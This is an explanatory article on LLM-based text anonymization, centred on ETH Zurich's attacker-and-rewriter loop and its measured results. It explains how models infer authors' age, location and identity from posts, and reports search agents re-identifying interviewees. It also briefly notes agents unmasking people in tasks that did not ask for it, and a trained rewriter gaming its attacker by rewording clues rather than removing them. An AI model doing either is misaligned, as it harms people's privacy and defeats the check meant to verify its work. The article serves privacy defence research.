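# Text anonymization with language models at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, and its limits

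## Why removing names does not hide an author's personal details

Text anonymization means editing a text so that readers can no longer work out who wrote it or private facts about the author. The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, led by Martin Vechev in ETH Zurich's computer science department, works on making machine learning secure and trustworthy. In 2023 its members showed that large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can be used to guess an author's age, income or where an author lives from ordinary posts. They have since built an anonymizer that uses the same ability.

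Remarks that look harmless can reveal where their author lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user complaining about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, named Melbourne from that phrase, which refers to a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in that city. The paper uses the example to introduce attribute inference, which means working out a personal detail, such as age or location, that the text does not state outright.

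Attribute inference reveals details about a text's author, while re-identification, a stronger result, reveals who the author is. Inferred details can lead to re-identification when they are quasi-identifiers, which do not identify a person alone but can in combination. Staab and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a few such details, like location, gender and date of birth, uniquely identify half the US population. Someone who inferred those details from a stranger's posts could look for a match in public voter records, and then link everything else in the posts, such as a mental illness, to a name.

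European law covers these details as well as names. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whether the person can be identified directly or indirectly. The EU is renegotiating parts of the regulation, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that member states want to keep this definition.

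### What GPT-4 inferred from real Reddit profiles

To see how well models do this on real writing, Staab and colleagues assembled PersonalReddit, a set of 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They picked eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. Then they gave each profile's comments to nine models with a short prompt. It cast the model as an expert investigator in a guessing game, told it to reason step by step, and asked for its three best guesses on each attribute. Earlier author-profiling software had needed training on labelled examples from the same kind of text, and here there was none. (The prompt has lasted. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still uses an adapted version.)

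GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%. It scored 97.8% on sex, where random guessing would score about half, and 62.5% on income, which had only 40 labels. Its 86.2% on location is more impressive because the model had to name a place rather than choose from a list. The scoring was a little lenient, since an age guess counted as correct if it fell within five years of the label.

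The models might have seen these old comments in training and remembered them. To test for this, the researchers gave the models the first part of longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced a few website addresses, two well-known jokes and little else.

The human labelling took about 112 hours, which would cost roughly $2,250 at an assumed $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. It was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, although the speed figure compares hours of human work with eight queries running in parallel. People could always profile a stranger by reading their posts, but at four cents a profile they can do it to everyone on a forum.

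GPT-4 is an old model by now. In the lab's tests, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 to 66% for the largest. A current attacker, meaning a model that tries to infer attributes or identity, could therefore probably do better than the 2023 results.

### Where the labels came from

The 85% figure depends on labels that the researchers inferred from the profiles, since nobody asked the 520 Reddit users how old they were or what they earned. The researchers rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and again for how hard it was to infer. Unlike the models, they could see which subreddit, or topical forum, each comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the harder cases. They produced 1,184 labels, and the main test used the 1,066 that they were at least "quite certain" about. As a check, they labelled about a quarter of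 the dataset twice, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels about which both were reasonably certain.

So an answer counts as correct if it matches a careful human reader's label, and an attribute that no reader could infer has no label. The labellers provided just over a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 profiles).

The choice of profiles also favours high accuracy. The researchers took comments only from 381 subreddits that they expected to contain personal details, such as forums for particular cities, professions or age groups, and the labellers collected profiles in which they found such details. About three quarters of the labels scored 1 or 2 for hardness, which means that the user had stated the detail or had written something that gave it away, such as "my wife and I". Accuracy on PersonalReddit therefore does not show how often GPT-4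 would correctly guess, for example, the income of a randomly chosen Reddit user. It shows that a cheap model can find most of the details that a patient human could find.

PersonalReddit's creators never released it because the profiles belong to real people, so outsiders could neither check the results nor build on them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) offered a public substitute, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They had GPT-4 invent 300 people, each with the eight attributes and a writing style, and had language models play those people in 103 Reddit-style threads. They told the models to let their background show without stating it. They then reviewed all 7,823 comments by hand and kept 1,110 labels where the human reading matched the invented profile. Every SynthPAI label can therefore be checked against a known true answer, which is not possible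 with PersonalReddit, but both datasets leave out whatever a reader could not infer.

GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI. Like other models, it scored about ten points lower than on the real data. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same, which is the main argument for using SynthPAI as a stand-in. When 40 people tried to tell its comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time. They judged most comments to be human, including 79% of the synthetic ones. But its users are less realistic than its comments. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that they have shorter posting histories and much shorter posts than real Reddit users, so an attacker has less to piece together.

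### Why masking leaves the clues behind

The standard commercial defence is entity masking, in which software finds and blanks out names, places, dates and similar items. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this software finds nothing to mask. A commenter finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and mentions having walked by to see it live after final exams. "Left shark" is a nickname from the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale, Arizona, and a person who could walk there after an exam presumably lived nearby. The exams also suggest that the commenter was a student. Masking software misses these clues because it searches for certain types of words, while recognising the location depends on the reader's general knowledge.

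*Beyond Memorization* had already put numbers on the problem. Staab and colleagues ran the PersonalReddit comments through Microsoft's Azure Language Service, with settings that blanked out people, places, organizations, events, dates, ages and sums of money even when the software was quite unsure of them. GPT-4 then guessed from what remained. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, in texts from which the software had supposedly removed every location. Here are the results for the five attributes that the software could handle (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), split by how hard the human labellers had found the inference:

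| Hardness | GPT-4 on the original text | GPT-4 after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 (follows directly) | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 (needs some reasoning) | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (needs a search and real effort) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helps most where the author stated the fact outright, but even there GPT-4 recovered more than two in five. It generally helps less as the clues get subtler. Level 4 is an exception because those inferences often depend on one name, such as that of a local event, which the software can detect. The last row deserves little weight because it covers only 13 labels by the paper's counts, so the fall from 69.2% to 61.5% is a difference of one answer.

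Masking also fell short on the synthetic data, where GPT-4 still correctly inferred around half of the locations. *SynthPAI*, a set of slides about the dataset by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, shows one case in full. The software replaced "Tokyo" and the name of a local ghost with asterisks. It left in mentions of an angry spirit, temples and the pixel art of retro games, along with a complaint about "game dev", and from these the model inferred that the author was a game developer from Tokyo.

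### Counting inferences instead of words

Researchers have usually graded anonymizers by recall. Human annotators mark the phrases that should be removed, and recall is the share of them that the tool removed. Staab and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this method with the example "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25".

Two phrases reveal the author's age, so a tool that catches only one of them has a recall of about one half but leaves the age unprotected. If the tool removes the second phrase, a reader can still work out the age from the other one. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, so a nine-year-old at the time was born around 1998, and the reader can use the comment's date to calculate the author's age when writing it. If the tool removes the first phrase instead, the second gives the age directly.

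The lab proposed grading anonymization by what a strong attacker can still infer from the anonymized text. The score, called adversarial accuracy, is the share of known attributes that the attacker guesses correctly, so a lower score means more privacy. Anonymizing the iPhone comment counts as a success only when the attacker can no longer infer the age. Nobody has to mark revealing phrases by hand, which would be hard for something like the left shark comment, where it is unclear which words to mark.

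A score of this kind is only as reliable as the attacker used to measure it, as the authors acknowledge. A text that hides personal details from GPT-4 may still reveal them to a stronger model, a model with background knowledge about the author, or an agent that can search the web. The score also has a floor above zero, since a model choosing between male and female will be right about half the time even if the text contains no clues.

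### Whether people can protect themselves

Authors might be able to protect themselves by being more careful, if they can recognise what a model could infer from a text. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short texts from a pool of 32 drawn from SynthPAI, and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes. Exactly one attribute was inferable from each text, and participants scored a hit if they rated it "likely" or "very likely". Someone answering at random on the five-point scale would score a hit 40% of the time.

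On average, participants spotted the attribute 48% of the time. Only 8% of them spotted it in all four texts, and 14% missed it every time. Over 60% spotted location and relationship status, but only 21% spotted occupation. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

Next, the researchers revealed the attribute and asked for a rewrite that would hide it while keeping the meaning. On the SynthPAI inference test, 27.6% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a plain prompt, succeeded on 50%. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal information in chatbot prompts, succeeded on 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words. Both Rescriber figures exclude the 22% of texts in which it found nothing to replace. Its designers built it for explicit identifiers, so this task was somewhat outside its intended use.

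Many of the failures came from editing the wrong words. One text read "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" One participant hid the author's education by changing "MBA" to "getting my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which still revealed the author's education. ChatGPT made subtler versions of the same mistake. In a ghost story about Munich's Residenz, it wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented that inference by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed "man".

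Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common, used in 60% of them, but had the lowest success rate, at 37%. Replacing a specific term with a more general one worked in 67% of cases. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

The participants were editing comments by invented strangers, and might have tried harder with their own. But they were told which attribute to hide, such as occupation, which people usually aren't when they post, and they still mostly failed. ChatGPT was also told the attribute, but not which words revealed it, and failed half the time. The lab's own anonymizer provides that information by passing an attacker's reasoning to the model that rewrites the text.

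## How the anonymizer works and what its authors' experiments showed

The SRI Lab's anonymizer alternates between two language models, an attacker and a rewriter. The attacker reads a text and tries to infer personal details about its author. The rewriter receives the text along with the attacker's guesses and reasoning, and edits the passages that revealed those details. The attacker then tries again on the edited text. Staab and colleagues presented this method, which they call adversarial anonymization, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), which proposes a variant, describes adversarial anonymization as the prevailing paradigm for text anonymization.

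### How a round works

The loop starts from the original text, t₀, and a list of attributes to hide. In round i, the attacker reads the current text, tᵢ, and produces a set of inferences, Aᵢ. The rewriter uses tᵢ and Aᵢ to produce the next version, tᵢ₊₁. The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of the listed attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds (five in the main experiment). Neither model sees earlier versions, so the attacker works only from what a stranger would see after publication.

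The attacker gets the guessing-game prompt from *Beyond Memorization*, but also rates its certainty from 1 to 5. The rewriter's instructions are to change as little as possible and to generalize without inventing anything. It may change "My husband and I" to "my partner and I", or just "I", but not to "my wife and I". Some other methods do invent details. IncogniText, for example, which *Look Twice before You Leap* also describes, inserts false attributes to mislead the attacker.

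One of the paper's worked examples is a synthetic comment in which a school principal in Cape Town praises Belgian beer. The principal writes "yebo", likes to drink Hoegaarden "by the coastal winds" at sunset, and mentions that "our bottle stores" carry it. GPT-4, used as the attacker, identifies "yebo" as the strongest clue because it is Zulu for "yes" and common in South Africa. Its guesses, in order, are South Africa, Cape Town and Durban. GPT-4, used as the rewriter, then changes "yebo" to "indeed" and "our bottle stores" to "local stores", and removes the mentions of the wind and the sunset. The attacker's next guesses are the United States, Canada and Australia.

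Microsoft's Azure service, the entity-masking tool from the lab's earlier tests, blanks out "Belgian", "afternoon", "stores", "students", "school" and "principal" in the same comment. It leaves "yebo" and the mention of coastal winds, and the attacker guesses South Africa three times out of three. Azure does hide the author's job, which the rewriter reveals by keeping "A principal's dilemma", because this example targets only location.

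Other texts take several rounds, and progress can be uneven. In another example, a 45-year-old makes fun of their own high school fashions. The first rewrite removes Texas, Madonna and "the late 80s", and the attacker's first guess goes from 43 to 38. The second changes the Spice Girls to "popular bands", yet the guess rises to 42, close enough to count as correct. Only when the third rewrite replaces neon windbreakers and shoulder pads with "certain fashion choices" does the guess fall to 28, and by then most of the joke is gone too.

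### Results on real profiles

For the main experiment, Staab and colleagues used the 426 PersonalReddit profiles with at most 1,000 tokens of comments, or about 700 words. They tested 13 language models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 made the final attack on every anonymized text. It correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 also anonymized the comments, its accuracy as the attacker fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five.

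The rewrites also kept more of the text's utility than Azure did. The paper measures utility as the average of three scores: GPT-4's rating of how readable the new text is, its rating of how well the meaning survived, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Azure scored 0.76 out of 1, and GPT-4's rewrites still scored higher after five rounds, even though ROUGE-1 favours Azure, which changes fewer words.

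Rewording alone does not explain the gain in privacy. When the researchers ran the comments through Dipper, a paraphrasing model, utility fell a lot and privacy improved only slightly. The strongest evidence for the design comes from a comparison that keeps the rewriting model fixed and removes only the attacker's inferences. Without them, GPT-4 with the same instructions did worse on both privacy and utility after five rounds than the full loop did after two. After five rounds each, adversarial accuracy was about ten points lower with the full loop. The attacker's feedback also improved privacy for GPT-3.5 and for Yi-34B, a smaller open model, although GPT-3.5 lost some utility because it changed more of the text.

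Location shows where the method works best. The table gives the share of location labels that GPT-4 still inferred, split by how precise the label was:

| Anonymizer | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4, one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4, two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4, three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

After anonymization, the attacker can rarely identify the city but still names the right country nearly half the time. After one round, GPT-4 was slightly worse than Azure at hiding countries. References to a city tend to be specific, so a rewriter can find and remove them, whereas an author's whole vocabulary can reveal a country. Countries are also easier to guess without clues. In the beer example, once the clues were gone, the attacker guessed the United States, which will often be right for a Reddit user. Fortunately,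 the city matters more for privacy, since far fewer people share it.

The method's advantage over masking shrinks when a text states personal details outright. Staab and colleagues also anonymized 1,000 medical exam questions, which typically introduce a patient by age and sex, and checked how often the newer model GPT-4o could still answer them. It answered 85.4% of the original questions correctly. After Azure's masking, it answered 81.5% correctly, and the attacker could still identify 64.1% of the personal attributes. One round of the lab's method, run with GPT-4o, gave nearly the same results, at 81.4% and 63.1%. A second round reduced the share of attributes the attacker could identify to 52.3%, but it also lowered the exam score to 77.6%.

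### Larger models and the price of a round

Stronger models made better anonymizers. The researchers tried five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, and each size gave a better combination of privacy and utility than the one below it. The largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, which anyone can download, nearly matched GPT-4. They conclude that better models help the defence as well as attackers. This is true for someone anonymizing a new post with a current model, but old posts stay online, and an attacker can come back to them years later with a newer model.

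Anonymizing a comment of about 100 tokens with GPT-4 cost under 3.5 cents per round. Three rounds could therefore cost about ten cents, while the attack in *Beyond Memorization* had cost about four cents for a user's whole profile. Cheaper models largely remove this problem. By the paper's estimate, five rounds with the smallest Llama 3.1 model cost a fifth of a cent.

Users of a hosted model like GPT-4 also have to send their unprotected text to another company. This is one reason for later work on small models, such as *GRASP* (2026), which trains one model to perform both roles on the user's own machine.

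### What human readers thought

GPT-4's ratings of its own rewrites would be weak evidence for their quality, so the researchers also asked people. They recruited 50 native English speakers to rate 200 anonymized texts, half of them from Azure and half from the first three rounds of the GPT-4 loop. Five people rated each text. They first saw only the anonymized version, and judged how readable it was and whether it looked like a typical online post. Then they saw the original and judged whether the meaning had survived and whether the new version was a usable replacement. All scores run from 0 to 1:

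| | Azure | GPT-4 loop |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Meaning | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Typical of online posts | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Usable as a replacement | 0.37 | 0.93 |

These figures use the median of the five ratings for each text, which discards outliers. With plain averages the gaps narrow, for example to 0.37 against 0.80 on readability, but the loop still scores much better on every question.

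The loop's lead is smallest on meaning, and its meaning score drops with each round, from 0.79 to 0.73 to 0.67. For example, in one text an architect compares growing up in Stockholm with life in a Colorado farm town, and remembers winters that were "freaking brutal". In the anonymized version, "growing up in one place was a whole different ballgame than another", and the cold season was "definitely noticeable". This version reads smoothly, and someone who hasn't seen the original might not notice anything odd, but it has little left to reply to.

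The study has two weaknesses. Participants read in the instructions that it compared standard tools with newer ones based on language models, and the asterisks made it obvious which texts came from the standard tool. They also rated only synthetic texts after one to three rounds, not the five-round rewrites of real comments used for the 41.6% figure.

### GPT-4 in every role

In the strongest version of the method, GPT-4 was the attacker inside the loop, the rewriter, the judge of utility and the final attacker. A text edited to stop GPT-4's guesses might therefore not stop another model's, and GPT-4 might overrate the utility of its own rewrites.

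To test the first, Staab and colleagues had other models make the final attack. Results with Claude 3 Opus and the large Llama 3.1 model largely matched GPT-4's through the first four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4's anonymization looked about four points better when GPT-4 was also the attacker. With one of the other attackers, the final score would have been around 46%, roughly GPT-4's result after three rounds, instead of 41.6%. The last two rounds may therefore have added little privacy against anyone except GPT-4.

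The human ratings ease the second worry, since they suggest that GPT-4's bias, if anything, favored Azure over the lab's own method. GPT-4 rated both kinds of text as more readable than people did, by 0.19 for Azure's and 0.11 for the lab's rewrites. It also rated Azure's texts as closer to the original meaning than people did.

The use of Azure as the baseline is a bigger problem for the readability comparison. The researchers again had Azure mask even doubtful hits, and it replaced them all with asterisks, which made the text hard to read. Microsoft has since added other options. It introduced labels such as "PERSON_1" in a November 2024 preview, and invented replacements, which can turn "John Doe" into "Sam Johnson", have been generally available since June 2026. These options would probably close much of the readability gap, but they would do little for privacy in the beer example, because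 Azure never detected "yebo". The researchers also tested a tool by Dou and colleagues that replaces personal disclosures with vaguer, readable text. It scored higher than Azure on utility but leaked more.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the main experiment exactly, because PersonalReddit is private and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a 2026 shutdown date for the GPT-4 version that the researchers used. But the researchers repeated their tests on the public SynthPAI data and found very similar trends, including for the downloadable Llama models, and anyone can still check those Llama results.

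### When a correct guess rests on a stereotype

Staab and colleagues describe a comment about which shade of lipstick the commenter likes to wear. The rewriter had removed every mention of the commenter being female, but the attacker still correctly guessed that she was. It is unclear whether such a text counts as anonymized. Nothing in it states the commenter's sex, but most people who write about wearing lipstick are women, so the guess is reasonable.

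The certainty ratings were meant to separate these cases. A rating of 1 means that the attacker relied only on biases, and 5 means that it found clear evidence. After five rounds with GPT-4, over 80% of the attacker's predictions had a certainty of 1 or 2. Of its 216 predictions about sex, only 11 had a certainty of 3 or higher, and all were right. Those with a certainty of 2 were right 69% of the time, and those with a certainty of 1 were right 66% of the time. Counting only predictions with a certainty of at least 3 lowers adversarial accuracy across all attributes from 41.6% to 7.7%.

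Which figure is fairer depends on what an attacker could have guessed without reading the text. If two thirds of the users were men, for example, always guessing "male" would be right 67% of the time. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) addresses this problem for anonymized datasets by comparing the attacker with a "privacy neutral" baseline, built from statistical information that an attacker could in principle have anyway. By this standard, some of the low-certainty guesses would not count as leaks. The lipstick guess probably still would count, because it depends on what this author chose to write about.

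There is also a case for counting stereotyped guesses in full, because an advertiser or a stalker can act on a guess even if the reasoning behind it is unsound. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects privacy leaks, treats a biased inference as a privacy risk even when the association behind it is not a social fact.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found both correct and incorrect guesses of this kind on a large scale. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated their demographics outright. A Llama model then inferred each user's country, gender and age bracket far better than simple baselines. An audit of 600 of its explanations found that it stereotyped technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent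 English as American and contemporary interests as young. The model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

An attacker that relies on stereotypes therefore tends to guess correctly about people who fit them and incorrectly about others. This makes adversarial accuracy harder to interpret, because a woman whom the attacker takes for a man counts as protected even if the anonymizer did nothing for her. The 7.7% figure is also imperfect, because it depends on GPT-4's own account of how it reached its guesses and excludes uncertain guesses that may still beat the baseline. The true leakage is probably between 7.7% and the mid-forties.

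Writers can still use the certainty ratings to decide when to stop the loop. They know their own age and address, so they can stop as soon as the attacker is wrong or merely guessing. After one round, half of the predictions had fallen to a certainty of 1 or 2, and further rounds brought little benefit once that had happened. Stopping then would save money and keep more of the text.

### Texts and attackers that defeat the method

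Some texts still contained real evidence of the writer's personal attributes after anonymization. Staab and colleagues reviewed every case in which GPT-4 was still confident and right after three rounds. They found ten about sex, seven about relationship status, five about education and one about occupation. Nearly all of these texts were about the attribute itself, with subjects such as giving birth, using dating apps or struggling with a college course load. The rewriter had removed the names of universities, but a post about student life still showed that the writer was a student. A human editor could not have hidden that either without changing what the post was about.

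The authors offer no guarantee against stronger or better-informed attackers. They consider such guarantees an important goal but note that researchers have struggled to provide them even for data in tables, which is much simpler than free text.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, built an attack that relies on background knowledge. Their attacker has a collection of anonymized records and three facts about one person, reworded so that simple text matching won't find them. The attacker searches for the record that best fits the facts and reads the rest of it. For example, someone who knows about Alice's social life and her recent job loss could find her medical notes and learn about her drug use.

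Xin and colleagues tested several anonymizers, including the ETH method, and say that approaches that remove or generalize details are susceptible to this attack. Azure's masking left 74% of the information in a set of medical records exposed. The lab's loop is particularly vulnerable here because the rewriter is instructed to change only what reveals a listed attribute. Job loss and drug use are not among the eight listed attributes, so both could stay in the text.

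## Later tests with small local models and attackers that search the web

Running the loop on GPT-4 exposes the unprotected text to OpenAI. Staab and colleagues replied that people can run open models on their own machines, and that every open model they tested beat Azure. But the best of these, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is too big for an ordinary laptop. They also acknowledged that the loop is only as strong as the attacker inside it. Later researchers tried models of about 8 billion parameters, which fit on a home computer.

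### A small model that sees leaks everywhere

In December 2025, *Look Twice before You Leap* tested the ETH reply by running the loop on Llama3-8B, which needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory when compressed. The texts were 525 synthetic conversations that the ETH lab had released alongside its private PersonalReddit data. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, made the final attack.

The small model edited far too much. It removed harmless details and the writer's style along with the clues, which turned expressive stories into vague summaries. The attacker kept reporting what the paper calls "ghost leaks", leaks that did not exist or barely mattered, and the rewriter acted on all of them. Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when unsure did not solve the problem.

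The paper's remedy, RLAA, adds an arbitrator between the attacker and the rewriter. The same small model plays all three roles. As arbitrator, it rates the validity of each of the attacker's inferences as high, medium, low or invalid. The rewriter receives only the inferences that pass, and the loop stops when none do. The design relies on small models being better at checking a claim than at producing a sound one.

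DeepSeek inferred 44.4% of the attributes from the original conversations. The table shows how much it could still infer after anonymization and how much utility the text kept. Utility is the average of DeepSeek's scores for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented content.

| Model running the loop | Inferred, plain loop | Inferred, with arbitrator | Utility, plain loop | Utility, with arbitrator |
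|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 19.5% | 21.3% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 25.3% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% | 20.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The paper measures how much utility anonymization loses for each unit of privacy gained. On Llama3-8B, the plain loop lost 0.27 of utility to lower the attacker's accuracy by 25 points. With the arbitrator, it lost 0.12 for 23 points, or about half as much per point. On 885 real Reddit posts in which people disclosed health conditions, the arbitrator lowered the attacker's success from 15.9% to 11.4% and raised utility from 0.82 to 0.86. Five human annotators compared 50 samples each, and preferred the arbitrated version 88.4% of the time and the plain loop's version 3.6% of the time.

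Model size doesn't fully explain the over-editing. Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly smaller than Llama3-8B, kept more utility in the plain loop than the much larger DeepSeek model did. The test also allowed up to ten rounds, twice as many as the main ETH experiment, which gave the rewriter more chances to over-edit. The arbitrator also made many mistakes, though these were mostly false alarms, which are safer for a privacy tool than missed leaks. When three annotators reviewed 200 cases, they found that Llama3-8B had passed about 95% of the genuine leaks, but that about 42% of what it passed was not genuine.

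### Training a small model for the job

In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained a small model on the output of a large one. They had GPT-4o run the loop on comments by 275 of the invented people in SynthPAI, and saved every version with the attacker's guesses and the utility ratings. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these records to rewrite, attack and judge utility. It learned to rewrite only from pairs in which the later version leaked less and was at least as useful. A second stage taught it to prefer the better of two rewrites. The resulting model, SEAL, runs locally, so GPT-4o sees only synthetic text.

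After SEAL made one pass over comments by 25 people it had not seen in training, GPT-4 could still infer 39.1% of the attributes, compared with 43.4% for the loop with GPT-4o. Two more passes with SEAL lowered the share to 26.3%, but also lowered utility from 0.93 to 0.86. To hide a software developer's job, for example, SEAL changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which no longer reveals the job but loses the joke.

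Papers disagree on how much SEAL damages a text. *Look Twice before You Leap* measured a utility of only 0.46 on its synthetic conversations, and attributes the low score to SEAL's training on many-round examples that never taught the model when to stop. *GRASP* measured a utility between 0.70 and 0.79 on SynthPAI comments like those SEAL had trained on.

GRASP, from August 2026, keeps SEAL's training data and first stage but replaces the second with reinforcement learning. For each comment, the model writes eight versions. A frozen copy from the first stage attacks and rates them all, and training makes the versions that beat the group's average more likely. The reward is

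R = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility,

where

privacy = 0.7 × (share of attributes with no confident guess) + 0.3 × (1 − attacker's average confidence).

A version scores −1 if its utility is below 0.55, or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original. Without the length limit, the model produced almost empty texts, which leak nothing.

GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made the final attack and judged utility. In the "hard" texts in the table, the clues come from context instead of direct statements. The SEAL and GRASP figures come from the round with the best balance of privacy and utility.

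| Anonymizer | Inferred, main set | Utility, main set | Inferred, hard set | Utility, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.88 | 46.5% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Qwen3 | 45.4% | 0.94 | 51.7% | 0.93 |
| SEAL | 26.2% | 0.79 | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| GRASP | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |

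GRASP hides more than the loop does with any of the three newer models, but it also loses more of the text. This trade-off looks worthwhile on the main set. On the hard set, the two methods are roughly equal when the relative loss of utility is subtracted from the relative gain in privacy, with 0.301 for the loop with Gemini and 0.294 for GRASP. GRASP scores 0.48 for preserved meaning on that set, compared with 0.72 for the loop with Gemini. A full round takes GRASP 13.8 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 for the hosted models, but GRASP costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o.

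The most important finding for the ETH method comes from a variant that GRASP's designers tried and rejected, which counted an attribute as exposed only if the training attacker guessed it correctly. The rewriter learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to make that attacker guess wrong. GLM-5, a stronger attacker, still inferred 43.0% of the attributes on the hard set, compared with 37.7% for the full design under the same test. Some of that gap may reflect lighter editing, since the variant also kept more utility. The final reward penalizes any confident guess, right or wrong, so that the rewriter has to remove the clue.

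The ETH rewriter is not trained against its attacker, so it has less opportunity to learn such tricks. But it keeps editing until one particular attacker fails, so using a different model for the final attack is a sensible precaution there too.

### From attributes to names

All of these tests measure attribute inference, not re-identification, and a text can allow one without the other. A post that reveals only that its author is an American man would fail on two attributes, though it doesn't identify him. A scientist's account of an unusual experiment may identify its author even with every mention of age, home and job title removed.

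Search agents, language models that can search the web and combine the results with clues in a text, have made the second case a practical concern. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 24 interviews with scientists that seemed to mention published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Some were theses, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

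Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection, by their own judgment of the matches. Several of the researchers work at ETH Zurich, but none wrote the anonymizer paper. Their agent also correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and gave 25 wrong answers. Those users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. People who publish their names probably take less care to hide than most pseudonymous users, so the 67% success rate is likely too high for the forum as a whole. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked people to their real identities even during tasks that didn't ask for it.

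### The ETH loop against search agents

In May 2026, Li, Wen and Li gave the ETH method its hardest test so far in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They ran a search agent on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and kept the 53 in which it found verifiable evidence pointing to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They then anonymized these 53 with several methods, including ETH's and their own, AURA, and had three search agents try to identify the interviewees again.

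To measure utility, they listed facts about each interviewee and observations about how that person used AI, and combined them into 4,758 pairs. Utility is the share of these pairs that a language model could still recover from the anonymized text. It matters to researchers who want to know, for example, whether experienced people trust AI less. Presidio, in the table, is Microsoft's open-source entity-masking tool.

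| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| ETH loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
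| AURA, adaptive list, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The ETH loop left roughly one in five of these people exposed to each attacker, far fewer than entity masking did. AURA with an adaptive list of attributes left fewer still, between zero and seven of the 53.

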